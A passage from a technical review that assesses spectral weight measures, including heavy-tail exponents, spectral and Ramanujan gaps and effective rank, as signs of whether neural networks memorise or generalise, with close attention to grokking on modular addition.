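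Martin and Hinrichs explain the limit by saying that the variance of the eigenvalue distribution becomes infinite below α = 2. That isn't quite right, since the variance of this density already becomes infinite at α = 3, and the mean does at α = 2. The statement is correct for the entries of the matching random matrix, whose variance becomes infinite at μ = 2, which corresponds to α = 2.

An infinite mean does not by itself show that a layer has overfitted. SETOL ("semi-empirical theory of learning") is an attempt to connect the two using a student–teacher model from statistical physics. The teacher is the trained layer, and the students are random matrices whose spectra have the same form as the teacher's. The layer's quality is the average overlap between students and teacher, for which Martin and Hinrichs derive an approximate formula that depends only on the layer's eigenvalues.

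The derivation rests on two assumptions. One is that the directions in the tail are enough to reproduce the network's test error. The other is that the eigenvalues in the tail multiply to 1, or equivalently

$$\sum_{\text{tail}}\ln\lambda_i=0.$$

This condition ensures that a change of variables in the average over students preserves volume. Martin and Hinrichs checked it on a small three-layer network and on public models, and report that it holds best when α is close to 2. In the small network, the two conditions coincided at the point beyond which accuracy began to fall.

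The value α = 2 therefore comes from observation and from its role as a boundary between two classes of random matrix. Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge that SETOL does not require α = 2 for the best quality. Unlike α, the second condition depends on the scale of the weights. Halving every weight lowers each logarithm by 1.39, so the condition can hold only under a particular normalisation.

They suggest that a layer with α below 2 may have to compensate for others that have learned too little. They also compare two large language models. All the layers of Falcon-40b have α between 2 and 6, while Llama-65b has many layers above 6 and a few below 2. They infer that Llama-65b performs below its potential, but this inference assumes that the ranges are correct, so it can't be evidence for them.

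### Surveys of public models

The best-known evidence for the theory is a survey of public models in *Nature Communications*. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, computed several measures from the weights of hundreds of models and compared them with the test accuracies their developers had reported. Two of the measures were weight norms, which reflect only the scale of the spectrum. The other two combined scale with shape. The main one, weighted alpha, is the average over layers of

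$$\hat\alpha=\alpha\log\lambda_{\max},$$

where λmax is the layer's largest eigenvalue. The other, the α-norm, adds up the eigenvalues after raising each to the power α. The table gives the share of the variation in test error that each measure explained within four families of image classifiers:

| Family | Models | Weight norm | Largest eigenvalue | Weighted alpha | α-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
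| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Weighted alpha did best on the two ResNet families, and the largest eigenvalue alone did best on VGG and DenseNet. But three of the families have six models or fewer. Models in a family differ mainly in depth, and deeper ones tend to be more accurate, so any measure that changes steadily with depth will score well. All four measures, including the plain weight norm, ranked the five ResNets perfectly.

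The table also does not test α on its own. Martin and colleagues say that the average α predicts trends with depth in a family of models less well than weighted alpha does. But weighted alpha includes λmax, so it depends on the scale of the weights.

They then extended the comparison to 108 models from 17 architectures, including only architectures with at least five models and a correlation in the expected direction. So the averages can show which measure is best when all of them work, but not how often the measures fail.

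The strongest result for α itself comes from comparing two OpenAI language models with the same architecture, GPT and GPT2-small. According to Martin and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT on deficient data and GPT2-small on a larger and better data set. Many layers of GPT have a large α, some as high as 12, while no layer of GPT2-small has an α above 6. The other measures wrongly ranked GPT as the better model. Weighted alpha, for example, was lower for GPT (7.0) than for GPT2-small (9.6), because many layers of GPT had unusually small weights.

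Among the larger GPT2 models, α was much less useful. Martin and colleagues write that its average decreases with model size, but their figures rise from 3.82 for the medium model to 3.97 for the large one, then fall to 3.81 for the largest. The larger models also had more layers with unusually high exponents. Martin and colleagues take this to mean that these models could have benefited from more training data.

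This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. Another of their examples is a ResNet-20 whose accuracy fell from 91.45% to 91.02% after compression. The average α was lower before compression, as the theory predicts for the more accurate network. But the original network also had two layers with α far above 6, while the compressed one had none. Martin and colleagues therefore use α both to explain the original's higher accuracy and to conclude that compression improved those two layers.

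*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) explains why measures of scale and shape can disagree. The networks came from a public contest to predict generalisation and differed in depth and training settings. Measures of scale predicted generalisation well across the whole collection but could do poorly among networks of the same depth. Measures of shape, such as α, did well at each depth but could do poorly when the analysis pooled different depths. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data vanishes or reverses within each group.

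The two copies of the modular addition network, one saved after memorising and one after generalising, have the same depth and layer dimensions, so the contest result suggests that a measure of spectral shape is the more promising of the two kinds of measure for comparing them. The result also means that a good score in a mixed collection of models may depend mostly on differences in architecture.

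Yang and colleagues (2022) extended the surveys to language models in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*. They trained hundreds of transformers, varying the amount of data, model size and training settings, added 51 public models from eight families, and compared 28 measures. Measures based on heavy tails correlated more strongly with test error than better-known alternatives did. Martin is an author of all three surveys and develops WeightWatcher, so none of the surveys is an independent check.

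Weight statistics can correlate with accuracy without a special theory of the spectrum. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports on 120,000 small image classifiers trained on four data sets. Predictors that used only simple statistics of the weights ranked networks by accuracy with an R² above 0.98. They could also rank networks trained on a data set that was not used to train the predictors. Unlike α, these predictors had to be trained on many networks of known accuracy.

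### Test accuracy is not the generalisation gap

Like the pruning studies, the surveys concern test accuracy, whereas memorisation appears as a gap between training and test accuracy. Two networks could both reach 80% test accuracy, one with 100% training accuracy and the other with 81%. The first has memorised part of its training set and the second almost none of it. A measure that tracked test accuracy perfectly would give both networks the same score.

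Yang and colleagues deliberately chose test error over the generalisation gap because someone choosing between models cares about how well they perform. That is reasonable for model selection, but it means that a good result in the surveys could come entirely from recognising undertrained models, as in the comparison of GPT with GPT2-small.

Testing α as a sign of memorisation would require networks that fit their training data equally well and differ only in their performance on unseen examples. Training on random labels is an easy way to produce extreme cases. Martin and Mahoney discussed such networks in their original paper, but said it was not obvious that random matrix theory applies to them and left the question to future work. Public models can't substitute for these networks. Martin and Hinrichs report that 80–90% of layers in large, well-trained models have α between 2 and 6, and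 that values below 2 are rare in the best ones. This is consistent with the claim that a low α means overfitting, but showing it would also require overfitted networks.

### Whether the tails are power laws

If a tail follows a power law, the fitted exponent should be about the same wherever along the tail we measure it. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, checked this with the Hill estimator, which gives a separate exponent for each part of the tail. A power law would appear as a flat stretch in the plot of these exponents. The plot for a 512 × 512 layer trained on CIFAR-10 had no flat stretch, although the tail looked fairly straight on logarithmic axes. They found no evidence of a power law in most of the other networks they examined, and statistical tests of the fits supported this.

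Martin and Mahoney had tested the fits differently, by comparing the power law in each image-classifier layer with an exponential, a stretched exponential, a log-normal and a truncated power law, which falls off faster at the end. Either the plain or the truncated power law always fit best. The two results are compatible because the best of five candidates can still fit the data poorly.

Martin and Hinrichs reply to another group of critics that a failure to find power laws probably comes from not estimating α and the start of the tail together. This does not answer Thamm and colleagues very well, since a Hill plot shows the exponent at every possible start of the tail. A better defence is that α can be useful even if the tail isn't a power law, as a summary of how fast the largest eigenvalues fall off. Martin and colleagues make a similar point about the early language models, where they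 don't trust exact values of α above 6 but do trust the difference between large and small values. But if α is only a summary, nothing in the theory of power laws makes 2 a special value.

Thamm and colleagues also found that most of a trained layer still looks random. The spacings between neighbouring singular values and the entries of most singular vectors matched those of a random matrix. Only the vectors with the largest singular values clearly differed. This supports the idea that the effects of training appear at the top of the spectrum, at least in image classifiers. They point out that this need not hold elsewhere, because a network that has learned to copy a random-weight network perfectly will itself look random.

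A matrix's shape can also bias α. In an untrained layer with 500 inputs and 48 outputs, the upper edge of the bulk is 3.6 times the lower edge. The ratio is 34 in an untrained layer with twice as many inputs as outputs. The first layer's narrower spectrum falls off more steeply on a logarithmic scale.

Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, found that this bias is large enough to cause wrong diagnoses of layers. Their correction, FARMS, analyses smaller matrices of one fixed shape taken from each layer. It improved results in image classification, scientific machine learning and language model pruning when α was used to decide how to treat each layer. The bias matters more for the claimed ranges, which apply the same limits to every layer, than for comparisons of one layer at two different times, because the layer's shape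 stays the same.

### Where the tails come from

α could be a sign of generalisation if heavy tails arise only when a network learns real structure, but it may largely reflect the training settings if training can produce heavy tails by itself.

One proposed cause of heavy tails is noise in the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Each batch is a random sample, so an update partly acts like multiplying the current weights by a random factor. Occasionally, a run of factors above 1 makes a weight very large, which can give the weights a power-law distribution. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020) showed that this mechanism works for the distribution of individual weights, but did not prove it for the spectrum of a weight matrix.

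The mechanism doesn't fit trained networks very well. It predicts that some individual weights are huge, and a matrix with huge weights would keep its tail after shuffling. But Martin and Hinrichs found that shuffling removes the tail in well-trained layers, and that the weights almost always follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially.

Heavy tails can also form without sampling noise. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) describes experiments by Kothapalli and colleagues in which small networks learned to imitate a teacher network, using all the training data for every update. Large steps still produced an outlier and then a heavy tail. The 2026 paper adds that a run whose tail appears at step 5 can end with about the same exponent α as one whose tail appears at step 190, so the final α is weak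 evidence of how the tail developed.

The learning rate also affects the spectrum of larger models. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate of a vision transformer from 0.001 to 0.1 widened the gap between the largest and the median singular value in every layer it measured. The effect varied about fivefold between layers and was weakest in the output layer. The gap shrank again beyond a critical learning rate.

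The best evidence for learned structure comes from tasks where researchers know what the network should find. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022), the correct output depends on only a few directions in the input. The network's spectrum stayed almost unchanged, gained one outlier or developed a heavy tail, depending on how it was trained. The networks with heavy tails generalised best, and the 100 leading singular directions of their weights had aligned with the relevant input directions. When the output depended on five directions, five outliers appeared beyond a heavy-tailed bulk.

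These explanations are compatible. Large steps may move the weights far enough to learn new features, and the data then determine which directions grow. Thamm and colleagues found that networks whose weights barely changed during training kept random spectra, unlike those whose weights changed a lot, and that the best generalisation lay between the two extremes. A heavy tail may thus be a sign that a layer has moved far from its starting point. Such movement usually helps on real data, but a network that memorises random labels also has to move its weights.

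### An independent test in 2026

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, tested the claimed ranges by training 100 fully connected networks on handwritten digits, to an average test accuracy of 96.8%. Each of the six layers had an average α between 3.8 and 4.8, so the claim that well-trained networks have exponents between 2 and 6 held for these networks.

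They then asked whether the reverse is true. In each trained network they replaced one layer at a time, either with its own weights from before training or with newly drawn random weights. Earlier work had found that some layers tolerate this with almost no loss of accuracy, while others do not. The results went against the ranges in both directions:

- Many networks stayed accurate after one of the middle layers went back to its starting weights, although the α of that layer was now far outside the range, usually well above 6.
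- Some networks lost most of their accuracy after a layer received new random weights, although its α was still about 5.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also computed α for 10,000 untrained 512 × 512 layers and found that a small but noticeable share fell between 2 and 6. They report similar failures for larger image classifiers and for the language models GPT2 and Pythia-1B. In another experiment they fixed the spectrum of every layer and trained only the singular vectors. They conclude that networks can generalise well whatever their average α, and that the usual values between 2 and 6 result partly from how people initialise networks.

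The first of the two results is weaker than it looks, because a layer with its starting weights is untrained and a high α correctly describes it as such. The other layers keep the network accurate. But the result does refute the idea that every layer must have a good α for the network to generalise.

The second result is more damaging, because a layer that has learned nothing and has ruined the network gets a good score. The random layer in the fitting example shows how this can happen, since its exponent depended almost entirely on where the fit began. It is less clear how often α would mislead someone in practice, since people rarely replace trained layers with random ones.

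Mason-Williams and colleagues also prove that scaling one layer up and another down by the same factor can make weighted alpha and the norms arbitrarily large or small without changing α. This makes α more robust than most of the measures in the surveys. But rescaling individual neurons, as in the earlier 2 × 2 example, can still change α.

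## The spectral gap tracked through memorisation and generalisation in modular addition

A grokking run is a good test for a spectral measure because the same network first memorises its training data and later generalises. Minegishi and colleagues tracked the weighted spectral gap and the Ramanujan gap through such a run, in a small network that learned addition modulo 67. The weighted gap rose sharply during memorisation and narrowed as the network generalised, while the Ramanujan gap fell throughout. They think one component dominates the weights of the memorising network, and that the generalising network uses its weights more evenly. This may be right, but shrinking weights could also narrow the gap, and some of the paper's definitions are unclear.

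The spectral gaps are a side result in a paper mainly about pruning. The first version, from October 2023, does not list them among its contributions, and the abstract of the version published in 2025 does not mention them.

### The network and its data

The network turns each of the two numbers into a list of 500 values, E_a and E_b, and adds the lists. The scores for the 67 possible answers are then

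$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((E_a+E_b)\,W_{\text{in}}\big)\,W_{\text{out}}\,W_{\text{unemb}}.$$

The network has four weight matrices, including the first, W_emb, which produces the lists. They contain 115,000 weights in total. Two connect layers of 67 and 500 neurons, and the other two connect layers of 500 and 48. The optimiser is AdamW, a standard training algorithm, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0.

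The first version of the paper used all 4,489 ordered pairs of numbers, and the later version uses 2,211, which is the number of unordered pairs of different numbers. The smaller set is a better test because the network adds E_a and E_b, so it always gives the same answer for 5 + 9 and 9 + 5. With a random 40% of the ordered pairs as training data, nearly 40% of the test pairs would be mirror images of training pairs, and a network could get those right by memorisation alone. With 2,211 pairs, the training set has about 880 examples and the test set contains no mirror images of them.

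### Grokked tickets

The main experiment adapts the lottery tickets of Frankle and Carbin. Minegishi and colleagues train a network until it generalises, remove the smallest 60% of its weights and reset the rest to their starting values. When they train the resulting "grokked ticket", the delay between memorisation and generalisation almost disappears, and test accuracy rises at about the time when the original network has only fitted its training data. Pruning masks taken before the original network generalised do not help. Grokked tickets also generalise faster than full networks in a one-layer transformer and on handwritten digits.

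A grokked ticket starts with a smaller weight norm than the full network, which might explain why it generalises faster. The test of this used two full networks, each with all its starting weights multiplied by a single factor. One factor matched the ticket's ordinary norm, and the other matched its sum of absolute weights. If the mask is unrelated to the starting weights, these factors are about 0.63 and 0.40 respectively. Both networks generalised much later than the ticket. By the end of training, all the networks had similar ordinary norms but different sums of absolute weights.

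Having fewer weights does not explain the speed either. Networks pruned to the same density before training, whether at random or by GraSP, SNIP or SynFlow, generalised more slowly than the unpruned network. Shuffling the ticket's mask within each layer, as Frankle's group did with image classifiers, would be a closer control. It would show how much of the benefit comes from the number of weights kept in each layer.

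The arrangement probably matters, because the mask contains part of the solution. Suppose a neuron's weights follow a cosine wave across the 67 inputs. The largest 40% in magnitude are where the wave exceeds 81% of its amplitude, so the mask marks the wave's peaks and troughs. This reveals the wave's frequency and position, but not its sign. The tickets' masks have periodic patterns, unlike the masks chosen before training. A grokked ticket therefore starts with information that the original network took thousands of epochs to find.

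With 81% of the weights removed, a grokked ticket generalised fully even without weight decay, although accuracy dropped sharply with 90% removed. Minegishi and colleagues infer that weight decay helps by exploring structures rather than by shrinking the weights. But the experiment shows only that a network no longer needs weight decay once it has a good mask. The mask came from a network trained with weight decay, and that network may have found the structure by shrinking the weights it did not need.

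### When the structure appears

To find out when the mask takes shape, Minegishi and colleagues computed it from the largest weights every 2,000 epochs and compared successive masks by their Jaccard distance:

$$JD = 1-\frac{\text{number of weights in both masks}}{\text{number of weights in at least one mask}}$$

Identical masks have a distance of 0, and two unrelated masks that each keep 40% of the weights have a distance of about 0.75. The masks and test accuracy both changed most between epochs 16,000 and 20,000. The two changes also coincided on polynomial regression and on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few of the input bits contain an odd number of ones.

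They also measured how periodic the weights were by splitting each neuron's weights across the 67 inputs into waves and computing the entropy of the waves' strengths, which is 0 if there is only one frequency. At epoch 2,000, when the original network had memorised its data, its weights still looked random, while the grokked ticket's weights were already periodic.

Minegishi and colleagues conclude that structural change drives generalisation. This cannot be inferred from timing alone, and the useful structure may begin earlier than the masks suggest. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer built its sine and cosine mechanism while test loss was still flat. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) concludes that ReLU networks trained on modular addition encode much of the correct algorithm while they memorise, and that grokking sharpens this algorithm rather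 than discovering it. A mask based on the size of the weights could miss this early stage, because a weak periodic pattern barely changes which weights are largest.

### The weighted gap in full training

Minegishi and colleagues averaged the graph measures over the network's four matrices and also plotted each matrix separately. They report the same pattern for the individual matrices, with the weighted gap rising sharply during memorisation and then declining.

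The Fourier solution gives some reason to expect the decline, because the sine and cosine of its strongest wave should produce two nearly equal singular values. This is one way for a network to use its weights more evenly. But the pattern does not hold everywhere. Hoang and colleagues found wider whole-layer gaps in their more accurate sparse classifiers, and *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) reports that the gap in the weight matrices opens at grokking on two language-like tasks.

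A simpler explanation is the size of the weights, since shrinking them all by the same factor shrinks the gap by that factor too. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes training on this kind of task as a competition between fitting the data and weight decay. Fitting dominates during memorisation, when the weight norms rise quickly, and weight decay dominates near the end. The weight norms could therefore make the gap rise and then fall even if the relative sizes of the singular values never changed. The norm also fell as test accuracy rose in the network of Minegishi and colleagues.

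Dividing the gap by σ1 would remove the effect of size. Another option is to repeat the experiment with the weight norm held fixed, as Truong and colleagues did in their study of grokking delays. Their networks still grokked. If the weighted gap also narrowed in such a run, the overall size of the weights could not be the reason.

### Whether the signs were removed

The balance explanation also depends on whether the gap is computed from W or |W|, which the paper does not make clear. A dominant component in |W| is normal even in a random matrix, as in the untrained 500 × 48 layer, but in W it would be a sign of learning.

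We can see the difference in the 67 × 48 matrix that connects the inputs to the hidden neurons, which is the product of W_emb and W_in. Suppose its weights are either random or form five cosine waves of equal strength, with the neurons divided evenly among the waves and the waves' positions spread out evenly. If the average squared weight is 1 in both cases, the gaps are approximately:

| Weights | Gap of W | Gap of \|W\| |
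|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.7 | 37 |
| Five cosine waves | 0 | 43 |

With the signs removed, changing from random to periodic weights widens the gap, because the absolute values of a cosine wave vary less around their average than those of random numbers with the same average square. If the paper used |W|, its narrowing gap would therefore be hard to explain by the Fourier solution and easier to explain by shrinking weights. If it kept the signs, the explanation in terms of balance is more plausible, since the ideal Fourier solution has no gap and a memorising network could have one. This is only a rough guide, because the four separate matrices may behave differently from their product.

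The early rise is also easier to explain if the gap is computed from W, which keeps the signs of the weights, than from |W|. With the paper's starting weights, the average gap over the four matrices is about 0.05 for W and about 10 for |W|. Any strong learned direction would raise a gap that starts near zero. A gap that starts at 10 would rise only if learning added to it faster than weight decay reduced it.

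### Pruning with frozen weights

An experiment by Minegishi and colleagues largely avoids the problem of shrinking weights. They took a network that had memorised its training data, froze every weight, and used an algorithm called edge-popup to search for a better mask.

Edge-popup gives each weight a score and uses only the weights with the highest scores. After each pass through the network, it updates the score of the weight w from neuron i to neuron j by

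$$s \leftarrow s-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_j}\,Z_i\,w,$$

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss, I_j is the total input to neuron j and Z_i is the output of neuron i. The product Z_i w is what the connection adds to neuron j. If this addition lowers the loss, the score rises, and the weight may replace another one in the mask. The algorithm updates the scores of unused weights as well, so they can return later.

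The table compares edge-popup, ordinary training with weight decay, and a combination of the two, all starting from memorised weights. The last two rows describe the run with frozen weights.

| Epoch | 600 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, weight decay | 53% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy, edge-popup with frozen weights | 68% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Test accuracy, both | 82% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
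| Weighted spectral gap, frozen weights | 0.612 | 0.810 | 0.479 | 0.358 |
| Ramanujan gap, frozen weights | −2.55 | −4.02 | −4.34 | −4.56 |

Choosing a mask was enough to turn a memorising network into one that answers 92% of unseen pairs correctly. But edge-popup is still a form of training. It uses the training labels to switch each of 115,000 weights on or off, which gives it a lot of freedom to build a new solution from the old weights.

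Minegishi and colleagues say that the weighted gap rose and then fell, as it had in full training. But in full training the gap rose while the network memorised, whereas with frozen weights it rose by about a third between epochs 600 and 1,000, while test accuracy improved from 68% to 80%. The rise may partly be noise, because accuracy varied by 16 to 19 percentage points at the first three checkpoints. Still, the gap widened as generalisation improved, which does not fit the idea that a wide gap is a sign of memorisation.

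The later fall from 0.810 to 0.358 is better evidence for their view, since weight decay could not have caused it. But edge-popup could have replaced large weights with small ones, lowering the norm of the weights in use. A comparison with random masks that keep the same weight norm would settle whether the lower norm explains the fall.

The table is also hard to match to the full training run. Ordinary training with weight decay took only 1,000 epochs to reach 95% from memorised weights, but in the Jaccard analysis the main improvement came between epochs 16,000 and 20,000. The paper does not explain the difference. By epoch 600 all three methods were well above chance (about 1.5%), so the table leaves out the start of the transition.

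### The Ramanujan gap and the printed bound

In the run with frozen weights, the Ramanujan gap is negative throughout, which would normally mean that the layers exceed the Ramanujan bound. Whether they do depends on the formula for the bound. Minegishi and colleagues print it as √(2k−1) instead of 2√(k−1), where k is the number of connections per neuron. At k = 20 the two formulas give 6.2 and 8.7, so a layer with σ2 = 7 would exceed the first bound but not the second. The two-sided bound of Hoang and colleagues is a third option.

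Random masks show how much the choice matters for this network. Suppose that the masks keep 40% of each layer's weights, which is the paper's usual density. The average unweighted spectral gap over the four layers would be about 54, not far from the 47 to 49 that Minegishi and colleagues report, so this is a reasonable guess. The average σ2 would be about 14.5, which gives:

| Formula for the bound | Average bound | Ramanujan gap of random masks |
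|---|---|---|
| √(2d−1), as printed | 9.0 | −5.5 |
| 2√(d−1) | 12.6 | −1.8 |
| √(d_L−1) + √(d_R−1) | 18.8 | +4.3 |

Here d is the average number of connections across all neurons in a layer. The first two formulas give a negative gap even for random masks because they don't account for the difference between the two sides.

The same figures suggest that the printed formula is a misprint and that the calculation used 2√(d−1). With the printed formula, the reported gap of −2.55 at epoch 600 would require σ2 to average about 11.5. At this density the singular values after the first have a root mean square of about 11, so they would all have to be almost equal, which is very unlikely for either a random or a learned mask. With 2√(d−1), σ2 would average about 15.2 at epoch 600 and 17.2 at epoch 2,000. Both averages are slightly above the value for a random mask but below the two-sided bound of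 18.8. The layers therefore probably satisfy, on average, the bound that suits their shape, and the reported gaps are negative because of the formula used to calculate them.

The downward trend is more informative than the sign. If edge-popup always keeps the same share of the weights, density can't explain the trend. A rising σ2 means that the masks become less like random ones. This could happen because they take on the periodic patterns of the Fourier solution or because a few neurons collect many connections, and four checkpoints are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

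The steady fall in the gap during full training is harder to interpret, because the network is not pruned and the paper does not describe how Minegishi and colleagues turned the weights into a graph. If they used a fixed threshold, weight decay could make the gap fall even for random masks, as explained earlier. If they kept a fixed share of the largest weights, as for the Jaccard distance, the fall would be evidence of a change in structure. If they used the σ2 of the weights themselves, with a constant bound, the fall would only mean that σ2 grew.

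They see support in Hoang and colleagues' work, where the Ramanujan gap also fell as accuracy rose. Those networks kept a fixed 1% of their weights, so the results are closely comparable only if the masks here also had a fixed density.

### Path length and clustering

Minegishi and colleagues also measured two properties of the network as a whole. The average path length is the mean number of steps on the shortest route between two nodes. The clustering coefficient shows how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other. For a node with k neighbours that have e connections among themselves, it is

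$$C=\frac{2e}{k(k-1)},$$

so a node with four neighbours and three connections among them has a coefficient of 0.5. The coefficient of the network is the average over all nodes.

The paper computes these measures on a relational graph, in which each node stands for a group of neurons across the layers and edges connect groups that exchange signals. The bipartite graph used for a layer's spectral gap is unsuitable because all the neighbours of a node are on the same side, so none of them are connected to each other and the clustering coefficient is always zero.

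In full training, path length increased as test accuracy rose, then decreased slightly and settled. Clustering decreased and then settled. Minegishi and colleagues think that the network's connections become sparser during the search for a general solution. Weight decay with a fixed threshold would have a similar effect, since it would push some weights below the threshold, and removing those edges tends to lengthen paths and break up triangles.

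With frozen weights, path length moved slightly in the other direction, from 1.964 to 1.959, while test accuracy rose from 68% to 92%. Clustering fell only from 0.733 to 0.719, with a reported variation of about 0.3 to 0.4. So the network can generalise much better with almost no change in either measure. The paper also notes that both measures settle at moderate values, as earlier work found for networks that perform well, but this is hard to test without a range for "moderate".

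### Using the gap to classify a network

Even if the rise and fall of the weighted gap is real, a single measurement is ambiguous because the gap passes through the same values twice. With frozen weights, the gap was 0.612 at epoch 600, when test accuracy was 68%, and must have been close to that value again between epochs 1,000 and 1,400, when accuracy was above 80%. Someone with one saved copy of a network could not tell whether it came from before or after the peak. Two copies from the same run would help only if both came from after the peak, or if that person also knew when the peak occurred.

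Minegishi and colleagues tracked the gap on one task, in networks that all went on to generalise, and did not test it as a predictor. They repeated their main accuracy comparisons with only three random seeds. They also did not compare these networks with one that memorises and never generalises, such as a network trained on random labels with the same weight decay. If that network's gap also rose and then narrowed, the narrowing would not be a sign of generalisation.

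*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tests the timing of a related measure more thoroughly, with 15 seeds on each of two modular arithmetic tasks. It tracks the effective rank of a network's first matrix, which is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses. All 30 networks grokked, at step 12,633 on average for one task and 15,567 for the other. The effective rank started to fall only later, at steps 18,933 and 22,267 on average. This measure could help confirm that a network has generalised, but it could not have predicted generalisation.

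A measure that changes before test accuracy does may still be a poor predictor of grokking. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) looked for structure in networks trained on modular multiplication. In 59 of 60 networks, the structure became visible earlier when the paper described the network's activity in a basis suited to the task. For two of the three primes, it appeared while the networks were still memorising. But the measure did not predict when a network would grok, and the paper concludes that changing before grokking is only weak evidence that a measure tracks progress.

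## Other spectral measures tracked during delayed generalisation

Minegishi and colleagues did not compare their networks with any that memorise and never generalise, so their weighted gap may only reflect training time or weight decay. Researchers who tracked other spectral measures through grokking have made some of these comparisons. The best-supported measures are the effective rank of the weights and a ratio that combines weights with activations. The gap between leading singular values has less support, because it widens on some tasks and narrows on others, and where it widens, it does so mostly after the network has generalised.

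### Effective rank

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, tracked every weight matrix in their networks. Their measure is a form of spectral entropy that uses the singular values themselves as shares, not their squares, and divides the result by the rank R of the matrix:

$$-\frac{1}{R}\sum_i s_i\ln s_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\dots}$$

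The normalised effective rank falls as a matrix concentrates on fewer directions. Despite the name, its maximum still depends on the size of the layer. For a matrix of rank R, the maximum is (ln R)/R, which is 0.038 for a rank of 128 and 0.012 for a rank of 512, so comparing a layer with itself over time is safer than comparing it with other layers.

They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, mostly following the set-up of Nanda and colleagues, and varied the amount of training data and weight decay:

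| Training data | Weight decay | Loss on unseen pairs | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | stays high | stays high |
| 30% | 1.0 | drops late and suddenly | drops at the same time in all matrices |
| 70% | 0 | falls gradually | falls gradually |
| 90% | 0 | falls early | low from early in training |

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, added a 12-layer fully connected network that groks on handwritten digits, and its rank also dropped when its validation loss did. Yunis concludes that neither grokking nor low-rank weights occur without sufficient weight decay. However, the last row of the table shows that a network trained without weight decay on 90% of the pairs found a low-rank solution that generalises, so the conclusion holds only when training data are limited.

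That row also strengthens the evidence linking rank to generalisation. The first and last networks both trained without decay, so decay can't explain why only one of them has a low rank. The weight norm does not follow the same pattern. The network trained on 90% of the data without decay kept many singular values above 1 and had a much higher norm than the network that grokked, yet both generalised and both had a low effective rank.

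Rank also falls without grokking. Yunis and colleagues found that it fell in nearly every matrix of an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model, none of which suddenly went from memorising to generalising. More weight decay lowered the rank further, until the weights collapsed and the network stopped working. Tasks may also differ in the rank they need. Yunis and colleagues suggest that a language model may have to memorise rare words, which could rule out a low-rank solution, while a classifier with ten classes may not need to memorise in this way. They also say that high-rank solutions might generalise.

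### Whether the rank falls at grokking or later

Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, disputes the timing. In fully connected networks trained on modular addition and multiplication, the effective rank of the embedding (the first matrix, which turns each number into a vector) kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after test accuracy had risen. At the moment of grokking, it was three to five times its final value in these networks and 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer.

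A measurement taken at grokking can therefore be misleading. Truong held the weight norm fixed at different levels and compared networks at two neighbouring levels. At grokking, their embeddings had effective ranks of about 46 and 48. After much longer training, the first was still at about 42, while the second had fallen to about 12. The first network had also only partly generalised, which one could not have predicted from the two ranks at grokking.

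The disagreement with Yunis and colleagues may come mostly from the architecture. Truong found that 87% of the total fall in rank had happened by the time of grokking in a transformer without layer normalisation, a step that rescales each activation vector to a standard size. The figure was 66% in the fully connected network and 25% in the same transformer with layer normalisation. Nanda and colleagues used no layer normalisation, so in a network like theirs most of the fall should come before or during grokking. Yunis and colleagues also looked at all the matrices, whereas Truong's main results are for the embedding.

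The final rank can be hard to identify, because in some of Truong's networks the rank levelled off after grokking and then fell again while the weight norm roughly doubled. Other measures change earlier. Truong cites a measure of how well a network's Fourier components work together, which on modular addition reached its final level an average of 1,700 steps before grokking.

### True and random labels

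Yunis and colleagues also compared training on true and random labels, which the studies of α and the weighted gap did not do. They trained a four-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, once with each set of labels. Both versions reached zero training error, but the inner layers had a low effective rank with true labels and a much higher one with random labels.

This is the clearest evidence that a purely spectral measure can separate memorisation from generalisation when both networks fit their training data. Neither weight decay nor a difference in training accuracy can be the cause. In the 2026 extension, Yunis repeated the test with a convolutional image classifier and a speech network. The results were similar but weaker, although the speech network did not fit its random labels perfectly.

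The two versions are extreme cases, though, and a network that memorises only a fifth of its data would be harder to recognise. The true-label network probably memorised some of its data too, since plain fully connected networks usually classify little more than half of unseen CIFAR-10 images correctly. The rank is also "much higher" only relative to a matching network trained on true labels, so someone with only one network would not know what rank to expect.

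The labels also affected the alignment between neighbouring layers, which singular values alone cannot show. Yunis and colleagues measured this alignment by comparing the main output directions of each layer with the main input directions of the next. The inner layers became aligned with both true and random labels, but the alignment lasted with true labels and later disappeared with random ones.

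### The leading singular values of attention weights

Yongzhong Xu has tracked the gaps between individual singular values in several papers from 2026. Two of the tasks resemble language more than arithmetic. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, describes the set-up:

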